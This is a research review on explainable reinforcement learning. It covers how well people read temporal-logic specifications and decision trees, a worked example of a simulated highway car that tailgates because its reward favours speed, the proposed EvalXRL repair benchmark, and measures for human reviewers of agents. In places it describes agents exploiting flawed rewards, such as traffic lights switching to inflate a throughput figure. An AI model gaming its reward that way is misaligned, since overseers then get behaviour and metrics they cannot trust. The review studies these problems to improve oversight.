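The formulas were very short and mostly concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. One common error was to assume an "always" that the formula didn't contain. Participants read "if red is on, it is on three steps later" as a rule for the whole run, but without the "always" operator, **G**, it applies only to the first step. Anyone who makes the same mistake with "if the car ahead is close, slow down" will approve a formula that doesn't restrict the car after its first decision.

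"Until" caused even more trouble. In ordinary English, "keep your speed until the left lane is free" leaves open whether the lane will ever be free. In linear temporal logic, the usual "until" also requires that the lane eventually becomes free. About half of the 57 students and nine of the eleven who thought aloud missed this requirement, and so did two of the researchers.

Greenman and colleagues concluded that people generally read formulas well but wrote them badly. That weakens the sceptics' case somewhat, because a reviewer mostly reads. But error rates of 15 to 24 per cent are high for trained readers of one-line formulas, and they suspect that longer formulas would reveal further problems.

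They also asked participants whether particular sequences of lights satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found that people did clearly better than chance in most conditions. The exception was the eleven students who thought aloud, whose numbers of right and wrong answers did not differ significantly when the sequence broke the formula. This group was small, but the result is relevant because reviewers are looking for such breaches.

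The errors extend beyond one course or university. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)*, gathered more than 3,000 responses over three years and sorted the mistakes into 14 categories. People attending a research symposium made many of the same mistakes as students.

### Length and new concepts

Even people who read every operator correctly can lose track of a long explanation. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, compared three ways of presenting the same kind of model to inexperienced users. A decision table has a row for each combination of conditions. For the highway car it would be:

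| Car ahead closer than 20 metres? | Left lane free? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes or no | speed up |
| yes | yes | move left |
| yes | no | keep speed |

*Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) summarises results in which people answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables than with trees or rules. Larger models made them slower, less accurate and less confident in every format. Questions about the logic of the whole model, such as those needed to validate it, were considerably harder than working out the result for one case. So a reviewer may do well on a prediction task and still be unable to validate the policy.

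Rules can be hard to use for reasons other than their size. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions, and the researchers believe many did so because they were rushing to get paid. The 367 were therefore better than average at the task.

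The researchers changed one kind of complexity at a time:

- Longer rule sets, with up to ten lines and up to five terms in each outcome, added about 10 seconds to the time people needed.
- Newly defined concepts, such as a name for "rainy and grumpy, or calm", added about 20 seconds as their number rose from one to five.
- Repeating the same conditions in more of the lines added a few seconds at most, with no significant effect.

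Readers were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was spelled out inside the rules than when it had its own name and a separate definition. People who write specifications commonly use such names, like "keeps_safe_distance" in the German traffic rule.

None of this complexity significantly reduced accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. But participants were slower and made more mistakes when they had to say whether changing one fact would change the outcome than when they only had to work out the outcome. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering such a question correctly were roughly a fifth of those for a simple prediction. Reviewers often ask this kind of question ("Would it still keep its speed if the car ahead braked?"). These rule sets also had at most ten lines, while VIPER's tree for Atari Pong has 385 leaves.

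### Seeing the model and missing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that showing people a readable model sometimes does harm. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model predicted prices rather than making an agent's decisions, and it was a weighted sum rather than a tree or a set of rules.

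In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. One group had no model. The other four each saw a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, with its workings either shown or hidden. The two-fact model added $1,000 for every square foot and $350,000 for every bathroom to a fixed amount. The four groups saw the same predictions for the apartments used to compare the groups, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

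People who saw the two-fact model's workings were best at predicting its output. For ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed the eight-fact model's predictions without seeing its workings, although following the two-fact model more closely would have improved their estimates.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see that the model added $350,000 per bathroom corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation going by the reported test statistics. It was about a third of a standard deviation in the second experiment, in which 750 new people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

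The two later experiments suggest why. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 participants, the difference returned, except among people who also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. That fits the results, though they did not measure attention directly.

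It is unclear how far this applies to reviewers, because participants had to price apartments, not look for faults in the model. A reviewer who expects faults is more like someone who has seen the warning. The researchers say that decision trees and rule lists still need testing. They also say that they designed the misleading apartments by reading the model's weights and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms, so seeing the model's workings did help experts who were looking for a fault to find one.

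### Display, training and smaller trees

Advocates of readable policies can reply that these are problems of presentation and practice. Some do have simple remedies, such as the warning about unusual apartments or a clearer name for an operator. In Electrum, a language for writing temporal logic, the operator for the next step was called "after". Students used it to join two statements, as in English, although it applies to only one. Greenman and colleagues renamed it "next_state" for later students, and their data suggest that this helped. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, likewise hoped that engineers who knew which wordings mislead people could avoid them.

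Siu and colleagues also accept that formulas could help people. They propose showing reviewers examples of the agent's behaviour next to the formula. They also suggest asking reviewers which of several specifications is right, rather than whether a single one is, because people tend to approve what they are shown. But they want researchers to test such ideas before anyone calls the result interpretable. Their own experiment gives a reason for caution, since participants preferred formulas written out in words but did not judge them significantly more accurately.

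Training probably helps if there is enough of it. Researchers made fewer errors than students in Greenman's surveys, and accuracy rose with years of experience in Vinter's. Short courses are less promising. Siu and colleagues report that in Vinter's work, such courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. In their own second capture-the-flag experiment, making participants work through example runs brought no significant improvement. Siu and colleagues suggest that practising breaking rules, as auditors do, may be more useful than practising writing them.

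Smaller trees are faster to read but earn somewhat less reward on harder tasks. They help less with imagining the sequences of events that a reviewer has to consider. For example, the highway car's tree has only three leaves, but its crash still takes nineteen decisions to develop.

The best reply may be that a computer can check the sequences instead. In the simplified Pong game, the solver produced a single losing game for the researchers to look at, which is far easier to judge than a formula. But someone still has to turn an intention such as "don't tailgate" into a formula for the solver to check, and even Greenman's researchers got 28 per cent of their answers wrong when translating in that direction.

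## The case that an explanation should be judged by the repair it makes possible

Rachum and colleagues propose judging an explanation by whether it helps someone change the agent's behaviour, because a reviewer who reads every rule of a policy correctly still has to make that change.

An explanation of behaviour is a true account of what the agent does and why, but it may lack the information needed for a repair.

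### What a true explanation can leave out

In the highway example, the local explanation is that the car kept its speed at second 11 because the car ahead was 19 metres away and there was a van on the left. This is true, but Keil (2006) notes in *Explanation and Understanding* that explanations are necessarily incomplete. This one lacks four things a developer would want before changing the car.

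The cause is that the reward has no term for following distance, and a reviewer can't learn that from this explanation or from the full tree. In *BXRL*, a separate paper from their proposal about repairs, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on the same simulator's reward. The agent first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the right, and after four million steps of training its survival rate had risen from 4 to 85 per cent. Then it learned to speed up. It crashed more often, but the extra speed gained more reward than the crashes lost.

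The reward can favour driving fast even when it leads to frequent crashes. If we ignore the bonus for keeping right, a car that drives at 25 metres per second for 40 seconds without crashing earns 40 × 0.2 = 8. A car at 30 metres per second earns 40 × 0.4 = 16 if it survives and 20 × 0.4 − 1 = 7 if it crashes halfway. The faster car earns more on average unless it crashes in at least eight out of nine episodes. A developer who knows only that the car speeds up near other cars might look for a bug in the training code, even though the agent has just learned what the reward favours.

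The explanation also leaves out the intended behaviour. People who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened rather than something else. In an example from *BXRL*, a lit cigarette thrown into the hay explains why a barn caught fire, but oxygen doesn't, because the buildings nearby had oxygen too and didn't burn. Similarly, the van alongside explains why the car kept its speed rather than moving left, but not why it kept its speed rather than braking, which the van didn't prevent. To ask why the car didn't brake, a reviewer must already know that it should have.

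The repair an explanation makes possible also depends on what the reviewer can change. Nobody can remove the vans from the motorway, for instance. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that people in different roles can act on different things. Developers can change the training data, for example, while users can only decide whether to trust or override what a system does. Knowing that the highway car doesn't brake when it is boxed in would help a passenger, but a passenger can't change the reward.

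Finally, the explanation does not show what side effects a repair would have. If a developer replaces "keep speed" with "slow down", the car brakes when the gap falls below 20 metres and speeds up as soon as the gap is 20 metres again. In steady traffic it would keep braking and speeding up, which is unpleasant for passengers and risky for drivers behind. Orgad and colleagues recommend checking that a change affects the behaviour it targets without affecting unrelated behaviour.

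Some explanations could supply more of this. In *BXRL*, Rachum and colleagues suggest first writing the unwanted behaviour as a number. Their measure of tailgating is

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D_{\text{close}}}\big[1 - \pi(\text{slow down} \mid o)\big]$$

Here $D_{\text{close}}$ is a fixed set of situations in which the car is close to the one ahead, and $\pi(\text{slow down} \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy slows down in situation $o$. The measure is the average probability that the policy does anything other than slow down. The highway car never slows down, so it scores 1, the maximum. The car with the edited leaf scores 0.5 when the left lane is free in half of the situations, because the measure counts every lane change as tailgating. A developer who reduced the score to zero would have a car that never overtakes.

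With a suitable measure, developers could ask which training experiences raised its value, or what smallest change to the policy would lower it to a chosen level. An answer to the second question, such as "slow down more often when the nearest car is close ahead", is itself a proposed repair. Rachum and colleagues describe how to adapt existing methods to answer such questions but have not built any of these adaptations.

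### Three ways to change how the car drives

Editing the leaf of a native tree is the quickest repair, and the reviewer can read the result, but it doesn't remove the cause of the fault. If the developers later retrain the car with the old reward, on roads where the episode ends before the crash, tailgating will again earn more reward than easing off, and the car will tend to learn it again.

Overriding the action at run time also works on a neural network. A separate program checks the situation at every step and blocks or replaces the policy's action when a rule applies, for example by forcing the car to brake when it is close and boxed in. The policy still has the fault, which reappears whenever the rule doesn't apply.

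Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, built a system called LEGIBLE that finds such overrides semi-automatically. It works in three steps:

1. Record the network for 600 episodes and extract rules about which actions it takes or avoids in which situations.
2. Extend each rule using symmetries that a person has written down. In the game Pac-Man, "don't go north if there is a wall to the north and no food there" becomes a rule for all four directions. In the driving tasks, a rule about changing to the left lane becomes one about changing to the right.
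3. Enforce each extended set of rules while the agent runs, and see whether its reward rises.

A significant rise in reward means the agent had learned the right action in some situations but not in similar ones. LEGIBLE then combines the sets of rules that helped. In a fast version of the highway task, this raised the average reward from 48.1 to 193.8, while training the network for twice as long raised it only to 74.3. At a simulated intersection, the rules raised the average reward only slightly, from 11.5 to 12.7.

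Like VIPER's weights, LEGIBLE depends on the reward. A rule that stopped the highway car from tailgating would lower its reward on any road where tailgating doesn't end in a crash, so LEGIBLE would discard the rule.

If the reward is the cause of the misbehaviour, changing it and retraining deals with that cause. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty for every second the car spends within the safe distance, which was about 45 metres in the earlier calculation. If the car ahead starts at 50 metres, the gap shrinks to 45 after five seconds. From then on, holding speed earns 0.4 minus the penalty and easing off to 29 metres per second earns 0.36, so any penalty above 0.04 makes easing off the better choice.

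A larger penalty chosen to be safe, say 0.5, can make the reward favour crashing. Suppose the agent is in dense traffic with 25 seconds to go, and another car fills every gap it leaves. At 29 metres per second the agent now loses 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14 per second, or 3.5 in total, whereas a crash subtracts 1 and ends the episode.

Designers often make this general kind of mistake. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies eight simple checks to the rewards in 19 publications on self-driving and finds several common design flaws. One check is whether the reward encourages behaviour nobody wanted. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people can't practically verify this by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and calls for automatic methods. So even a reviewer who correctly blames the reward may not know what to replace it with, and has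 to review the retrained agent from scratch.

### From explaining to fixing

Rachum and colleagues base their proposal on a long-standing idea in psychology that explaining the past helps people predict and control the future. They cite Tania Lombrozo's review *The structure and function of explanations* (2006), which reports this view and adds evidence that explanations guide how people generalise.

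In one experiment, participants learned that an animal in an invented category had a property, then judged whether other animals had it. Without an explanation, they went by how similar the animals were overall. When the researcher told them which feature caused the property, they looked for that feature and almost ignored similarity. An explanation could help a reviewer of the highway car in the same way. A reviewer who knows only that the car crashed beside a van might test it with more vans, but one who knows that it never brakes when it can't change lanes will also expect a crash beside a lorry or a barrier.

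Lombrozo (2011), in *The Instrumental Value of Explanations*, describes a further experiment in which people studied eight robots of two kinds. An obvious rule sorted six of them correctly, and a subtler one sorted all eight. Participants asked to explain why each robot belonged to its kind found the subtler rule more often than those who described the robots or thought aloud. But when no rule fitted every case, being asked to explain slowed learning. Lombrozo also warns in the earlier review that explanations built on false beliefs can perpetuate mistakes.

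Lombrozo argues that explanations are useful for intervening, but not that understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it. Rachum and colleagues go further by treating successful intervention as the test of understanding. They cite *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), which Lombrozo co-wrote, as a recent version of the ability-based view, which holds that to understand something is to be able to do certain things with it. But Chen and colleagues present this as one of two main views, without endorsing either. The other is the model-based view, which holds that understanding consists in having the right internal picture and that good performance is only evidence of it.

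Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up stored measurements and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other applies Newton's law, ignores air resistance and gets 76 per cent. The look-up program scores higher but fails for any time that isn't in its table. A developer who relies on a memorised list of fixes has a similar problem. The rule "If the car hits the one in front, add a distance term" would repair the highway car if the reward is at fault, but not if the training roads were too easy.

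*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* avoids this difficulty by making a more modest claim. It treats solving a problem that nobody else can solve as evidence that an insight into a model is real, without equating the two. Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to judge explanations of neural networks partly by the decisions they make possible. They add that researchers too often compare explanation methods only with each other, when the more important comparison is with what a developer would do without any explanation.

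### EvalXRL

In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed a benchmark called EvalXRL that turns the repair view into a measurement. They contrast it with the usual measures, such as satisfaction ratings, fidelity and prediction tasks. It would work as follows:

1. The researchers break an agent on purpose by changing its training code or its environment.
2. They give the broken agent to a "coder", an AI system built on a language model that can write and run programs. The coder gets the source code, the agent's parameters and one explanation method, packaged with its papers, documentation and tools.
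3. The coder uses the method as often as it likes within a budget, changes the settings to test its guesses, and may retrain the agent. It has no internet access.
4. The coder submits a repaired agent, and a separate program that it can't alter measures how well the agent performs.

One planned environment is Treasure Grid, a six-by-six board with large treasures worth 10, small ones worth 1 and pits worth −5. In one fault, the researchers set the discount factor γ to 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure two steps later is then worth 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, less than a small treasure now, so the agent collects small treasures nearby instead. Cutting the reward for large treasures from 10 to 1.5 can have the same effect, as can clipping the rewards in training so that both kinds of treasure count the same. As with the highway car, one tree could fit all three causes, although each needs a different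 repair.

Other faults involve a data centre's cooling system, which might have been trained only on summer weather or have a sensor that reads 5°C too high. Another involves a set of traffic lights that switch back and forth to inflate a throughput figure while the queues grow.

Two controls show how much an explanation adds. In the no-method baseline, the coder gets everything except an explanation method. In the other, which Rachum and colleagues call the cheat oracle, the coder gets a plain description of the fault. The repair score is

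$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

where $P_{\text{post}}$ is the agent's performance after the repair, $P_{\text{broken}}$ its performance before, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ that of an agent without the fault. The main version of the score counts anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1.

Suppose the broken agent averages 2 points per episode and the clean one 10. The other numbers in this table are invented too:

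| What the coder gets | Performance after repair | Score before limiting | Difference from no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5 | 0.375 | – |
| Helpful explanation | 7 | 0.625 | +0.25 |
| Misleading explanation | 1 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Description of the fault | 9 | 0.875 | +0.5 |

The last column gives the main result for each method, though Rachum and colleagues would normally calculate it from the limited scores. The helpful explanation gets credit for 0.25, not 0.625, because the coder would have achieved the rest alone. The misleading one leaves the agent worse than before the repair. The limited score would record this as 0, so the researchers plan to report the unlimited score as well. They would run each combination of method and fault at least six times.

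They have three hypotheses. They expect different methods to help with different faults, so no single ranking of methods would make sense. They expect the coder that knows the fault to score high but not always perfectly, because making a repair can be harder than finding the cause. They also expect at least one explanation method to make the coder do significantly worse on some fault than it would with no explanation.

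They think such harm is most likely when a method reports something true that isn't the cause. For the highway car, a method might correctly report that the van affects the car's choice. The coder might then spend its whole budget on lane changes, and the car would still never brake.

EvalXRL is so far only a design. Rachum and colleagues named a pilot run as their next step, and no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Tree extraction is fifth on their list of methods, and they plan to start with the first three or four, so the first results may not cover trees.

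With a failure like the highway car's, the formula could also count a correct repair as damage if it measured performance by the original reward. On the road where the car ahead starts at 50 metres, the tailgating car earns 16, while a car that eases off after five seconds earns 5 × 0.4 + 35 × 0.36 = 14.6. Rachum and colleagues allow for a separate scoring function, but whoever writes it could forget following distance too. The formula also needs a clean agent for comparison. The researchers have one because they inserted the fault themselves, but developers whose own reward is at fault do not.

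### Repair without understanding, and understanding without repair

A coder can sometimes repair an agent without understanding it. In EvalXRL, it could retrain the agent with several discount factors and keep the best. Tappler and colleagues' results suggest that repair without understanding is not rare. For comparison, they generated random rules with the same lengths and kinds of condition as the extracted ones, but without using the symmetries. In three of the five driving tasks, the random sets raised the reward more often than the extended ones. In the fast highway task, 20 per cent of the random sets helped, against 12 per cent of the extended sets. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their symmetries may not have suited these tasks, or that the agents had other faults. Either way, someone could have used the random rules to improve the agent without knowing what had been wrong.

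Rachum and colleagues concede that a method could raise the repair score without helping the coder understand the misbehaviour. They considered checking whether the coder had identified the cause, but expect such judgements to be too subjective for a main result. It might help to give the coder a second agent that behaves the same way for a different reason, because a coder that had only been lucky the first time would probably try the same repair again.

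Conversely, a person can know exactly what is wrong and be unable to fix it. Results from the coder that knows the fault give some idea of how much skill matters, and subtracting the baseline removes some, but not all, of the effect of skill. A weak coder might fail with any explanation, while a very strong one might spot the discount factor of 0.3 in the source code at once, so that even an excellent explanation would add nothing. The score also depends on how well the researchers package each method, since clearer documentation could raise it without any change to the explanations.

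Rachum and colleagues use an AI coder because it is far cheaper and faster than recruiting people. They accept that a method that helps the coder may not help a person, but think that one that fails with the coder is unlikely to help people either. The first concern is especially relevant to trees, because a language model can write a short program to search a tree far too large for a person to read. The second claim seems doubtful for video clips and importance maps, which people take in at a glance and a coder may handle poorly. The researchers plan to compare the coder's verdicts with those of about a dozen software engineers, and until then they regard EvalXRL as a filter rather than a replacement for human studies. They also argue that the results would matter in their own right, because AI coders may take over more of this debugging.

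People also want explanations for purposes other than repair. After a crash, an investigator may need to establish whether the designers ever penalised tailgating, which matters for liability even if the car is scrapped. A passenger needs to know when to take the wheel. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that explanations also serve trust and accountability, and that a method could be excellent for either without helping anyone repair an agent.

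## How understanding of an agent's failures is measured

Most researchers who test explanations on people don't test whether those people can use them to repair the agent. They ask participants to rate how well they understand the agent, or set questions that someone who understands it should be able to answer. Rachum and colleagues point out that each kind of test is based on a different idea of understanding. Ratings are based on the idea that if enough people feel they understand an agent, they do, and prediction tasks on the idea that understanding an agent means being able to say what it will do.

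A person can pass one test and fail another. For example, someone may correctly predict the highway car's next action but not notice that it never brakes.

### A catalogue of objective measures

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers in this field often don't test their explanations on people, and that those who do tend to ask for opinions. They therefore collected measures based on what people do and divided them by purpose into debugging, where developers check an agent before release or investigate it after something has gone wrong, and teaming, where people work alongside an agent while it runs.

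| Purpose | Measure | What researchers record | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Next action | How often people predict the agent's next action or actions | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long tasks |
| Debugging | Goal | How often people pick the agent's goal from a list | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Debugging | Sub-goal | How often people predict what the agent will try to achieve next | Nobody agrees on what a sub-goal is |
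| Debugging | Changed situation | Whether people can find a change to the situation that would change the action | The smallest such change is costly to compute |
| Debugging | Time taken | Seconds per answer | Very noisy |
| Teaming | Task completion | The score people and agents reach | People may do well without an explanation |
| Teaming | Conflict | How often teammates get in each other's way | Hard to measure |
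| Teaming | Time taken | Seconds per answer | Noisy, and may be unrelated to how well the team works |

Gyevnar and Towers note that decision trees suit the "changed situation" measure because people can go through the tree again with new values. In the highway car's tree, for example, widening the gap from 19 metres to 21 changes the decision from "keep speed" to "speed up".

A participant could do well on all five debugging measures without finding any bugs. Rachum and colleagues similarly note that task completion appears as a measure only under teaming, and they designed their repair score to fill that gap. Other researchers have asked participants to rate explanations, write descriptions of the agent, predict whether the agent will succeed, or look for the fault.

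### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

Many of the rating questions in this field come from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The same team's *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) prints the scales in full. After using a system that comes with explanations, participants rate seven statements from 1 to 5, for example that the explanation is satisfying, complete or detailed enough. A separate scale of eight statements measures trust, including whether participants find the system predictable and whether they are wary of it.

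These scales have no chance level, a score that guessing alone would be expected to produce. A 3 is only the middle of the scale, and someone who has read nothing can tick 4 for every item. The team warns that people may feel satisfied with an understanding that is patchy or wrong. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants rated whether videos of Pac-Man agents had helped them recognise the agents' strategies. They could hardly judge that without being told the actual strategies.

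Trust ratings can also mislead because high trust in a faulty agent is a bad result. Someone who reads the highway car's tree carefully should trust the car less afterwards. Researchers who count any rise in trust as a success would rate that tree poorly, even though it helped the reader see the car's faults.

### Written accounts

Participants can instead explain in their own words how the agent works, and a scorer compares their account with an expert's. *Measures for explainable AI* breaks an expert's account of a car's cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations between them and six complete statements. A participant's score is the share of these that appear in their own account. Hardly anyone would produce six correct statements by luck, so the score expected from guessing is close to zero.

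However, the score depends on how complete the expert's account is, since a participant who leaves out something the expert also forgot still gets full marks. A good account of a system also doesn't guarantee good performance with it, or the reverse. *Measures for explainable AI* cites one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or mistaken idea of how it worked. The paper therefore recommends using more than one method.

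### Predicting the next action

In the usual prediction task, a participant sees a situation and picks the action the agent will take. The highway simulator has five actions, so a random guess is right 20 per cent of the time. As with fidelity, rare situations hardly affect the score, so someone who always answers "speed up" scores very well if the car is nearly always on an open road. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the situations deliberately.

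Scoring answers as right or wrong also works badly when there are many possible actions, as Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, explain. They had 86 people predict which of 36 squares an agent would take in a larger version of noughts and crosses. A random guess there is right about 3 per cent of the time. When nearly everyone is wrong, the score can't separate people who were close from people who had no idea. Koujalgi and colleagues propose giving partial credit based on the agent's own estimates:

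$$\text{loss} = Q(s, a_{\text{agent}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{predicted}})$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of how good action $a$ is in situation $s$. A participant is not penalised for picking a different move that the agent rates as equally good.

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues used this measure in *Loss in Value* to compare two versions of an explanation, with 69 participants making 17 predictions each. The versions differed noticeably on only one prediction under right-or-wrong scoring, but on six under partial credit. The differences arose because only one version listed the agent's top five moves from the previous turn, and people tended to pick from this list. Doing so helped them in three of the six cases, where the game was continuing much as before, and misled them in the other three, where the latest move had changed the situation. So people can score well on a prediction task by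 copying from the explanation, without understanding the agent.

Partial credit can favour a participant who has missed the fault if the agent's estimates are part of that fault. Suppose the highway car is boxed in with ten seconds left, too little time for it to hit the car ahead. Keeping its speed earns 10 × 0.4 = 4, slowing down earns 10 × 0.36 = 3.6, and moving left into the van earns 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. A participant who wrongly predicts "move left" loses 4.6, while one who wrongly predicts "slow down" loses only 0.4, despite being the one who missed the tailgating.

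### Predicting the goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. They asked about goals because an agent's next move may reveal little about what it is trying to achieve over hundreds of moves. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, and a random guess would be right 25 per cent of the time.

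| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating of own understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Importance map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the videos and the next-action descriptions about equally well, but got nearly twice as many answers right with the videos. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, although these led to the second-highest score. If Towers and colleagues had collected only ratings, they would have ranked the four explanations incorrectly.

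Participants did clearly better than chance on all four goals only with the videos. With the forecasts, they did well mainly on the agent that tried to lose a life, which they identified 50.5 per cent of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. With the importance maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal, which suggests that participants consistently misread the maps.

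The meaning of a score also depends on the number of options. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants chose between only two goals for a Pac-Man agent, so a score of 53 per cent, the best result in the table above, would have been barely better than guessing.

A reviewer could score perfectly on questions about an agent's goals without noticing a failure. For example, they could correctly say that the highway car is trying to drive fast without crashing, and miss that it tailgates. The answer key also records the reward the agent was trained on, so it may be wrong in the cases that matter most. A participant who saw that Langosco's coin agent was heading for the end of the level rather than the coin would be marked wrong.

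### Predicting success or failure

A developer may care more about whether an agent will cope in a new setting than about how it behaves. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could predict this for agents that had to reach a goal in a simple building of four rooms. Participants watched ten videos of an agent and then judged whether it would succeed from various starting points.

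The groups were right 63 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on which videos they had seen. Random guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. But each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so always answering "fail" would have scored 75 per cent if the questions covered the rooms evenly.

In another task, participants chose which of three videos showed what the agent really did next, in a room where it usually failed. Guessing would have scored 33 per cent on average. Two groups had seen only videos that started in a room where the agent did well, and they scored 4 and 15 per cent. These scores are so far below chance that the videos must have misled people. A third group, which had seen the agent in many different places, scored 36 per cent. Each group had only ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

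### Looking for the fault

Some tasks come closer to a reviewer's job by asking participants which of two agents is better, or which is faulty, with a 50 per cent chance of guessing right. Researchers then need a standard for "better", and sensible standards can conflict. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) compares Pac-Man agents by both score and survival. The agent that avoided ghosts had the lowest average score, 944 against 2,036 for the one that hunted them, but it survived about nine times as long. Participants may also pick the right agent just by seeing that the other one crashes more, without knowing what is wrong with it.

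Participants who have to name the fault would guess correctly 25 per cent of the time from a list of four possible faults, and almost never with a blank box. But with a blank box, someone has to decide whether "it drives too aggressively" counts as a correct answer for the highway car. Researchers also have to build in the fault beforehand, and if they tell participants that there is one, they have already done part of the reviewer's work. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the participant knows the cause.

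In a validation task, participants see a policy or specification and judge whether everything it allows is acceptable. If half of the specifications are valid, a random guess is right half the time. Participants can also correctly answer "invalid" for a wrong reason, so it would be sensible to ask them for an example of unacceptable behaviour that the specification allows. For the formula that lets the car slow down "eventually", a good example is the run in which the car brakes only at the third decision and crashes. No single example can show that a specification is valid, so it is harder to tell whether a participant who approves one has checked it or simply found nothing objectionable.

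### Hits and false alarms

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. A reviewer can err by letting a faulty agent through or by stopping a sound one. A single accuracy percentage is especially misleading when people judge whether an agent is faulty, because it doesn't separate these two errors.

Suppose a share $p$ of the agents are faulty. The hit rate $h$ is the share of faulty agents that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of sound agents that the reviewer flags. The reviewer is right about each faulty agent flagged and each sound agent approved, so

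$$\text{accuracy} = p\,h + (1-p)(1-f)$$

A reviewer who approves everything has $h = 0$ and $f = 0$, so they find no faults but still have an accuracy of $1 - p$. That is 50 per cent if half of the agents are faulty and 95 per cent if one in twenty is.

A balanced set of agents exposes this reviewer but doesn't solve the problem. When $p$ is one half, the formula becomes

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(h - f)$$

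so reviewers with very different habits get the same score if the gap between their two rates is the same. The table compares three invented reviewers. The last three columns are for 1,000 agents, of which 50 are faulty.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, half faulty | Faults found | False alarms | Accuracy, 1 in 20 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 95% |
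| Slow to flag | 50% | 10% | 70% | 25 | 95 | 88% |
| Quick to flag | 90% | 50% | 70% | 45 | 475 | 52% |

When faults are rare, the reviewer who does nothing useful has the highest accuracy. The other two can't be ranked by accuracy, because they tie on the balanced set and their order on the realistic set depends mostly on false alarms. The quick reviewer finds 20 more faults but raises 380 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra fault. That trade-off is worthwhile if a missed fault means a motorway crash and a false alarm means ten minutes of extra checking.

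Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing such judgements with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can spot errors from how readily they report them. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that every agent strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, and that the reviewer flags those above some threshold. Faulty agents seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. If both follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

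$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the slow reviewer this gives $z(0.5) - z(0.1) = 0 + 1.28 = 1.28$, and for the quick one $z(0.9) - z(0.5) = 1.28 - 0 = 1.28$. They are equally good at telling faulty agents from sound ones and differ only in their threshold.

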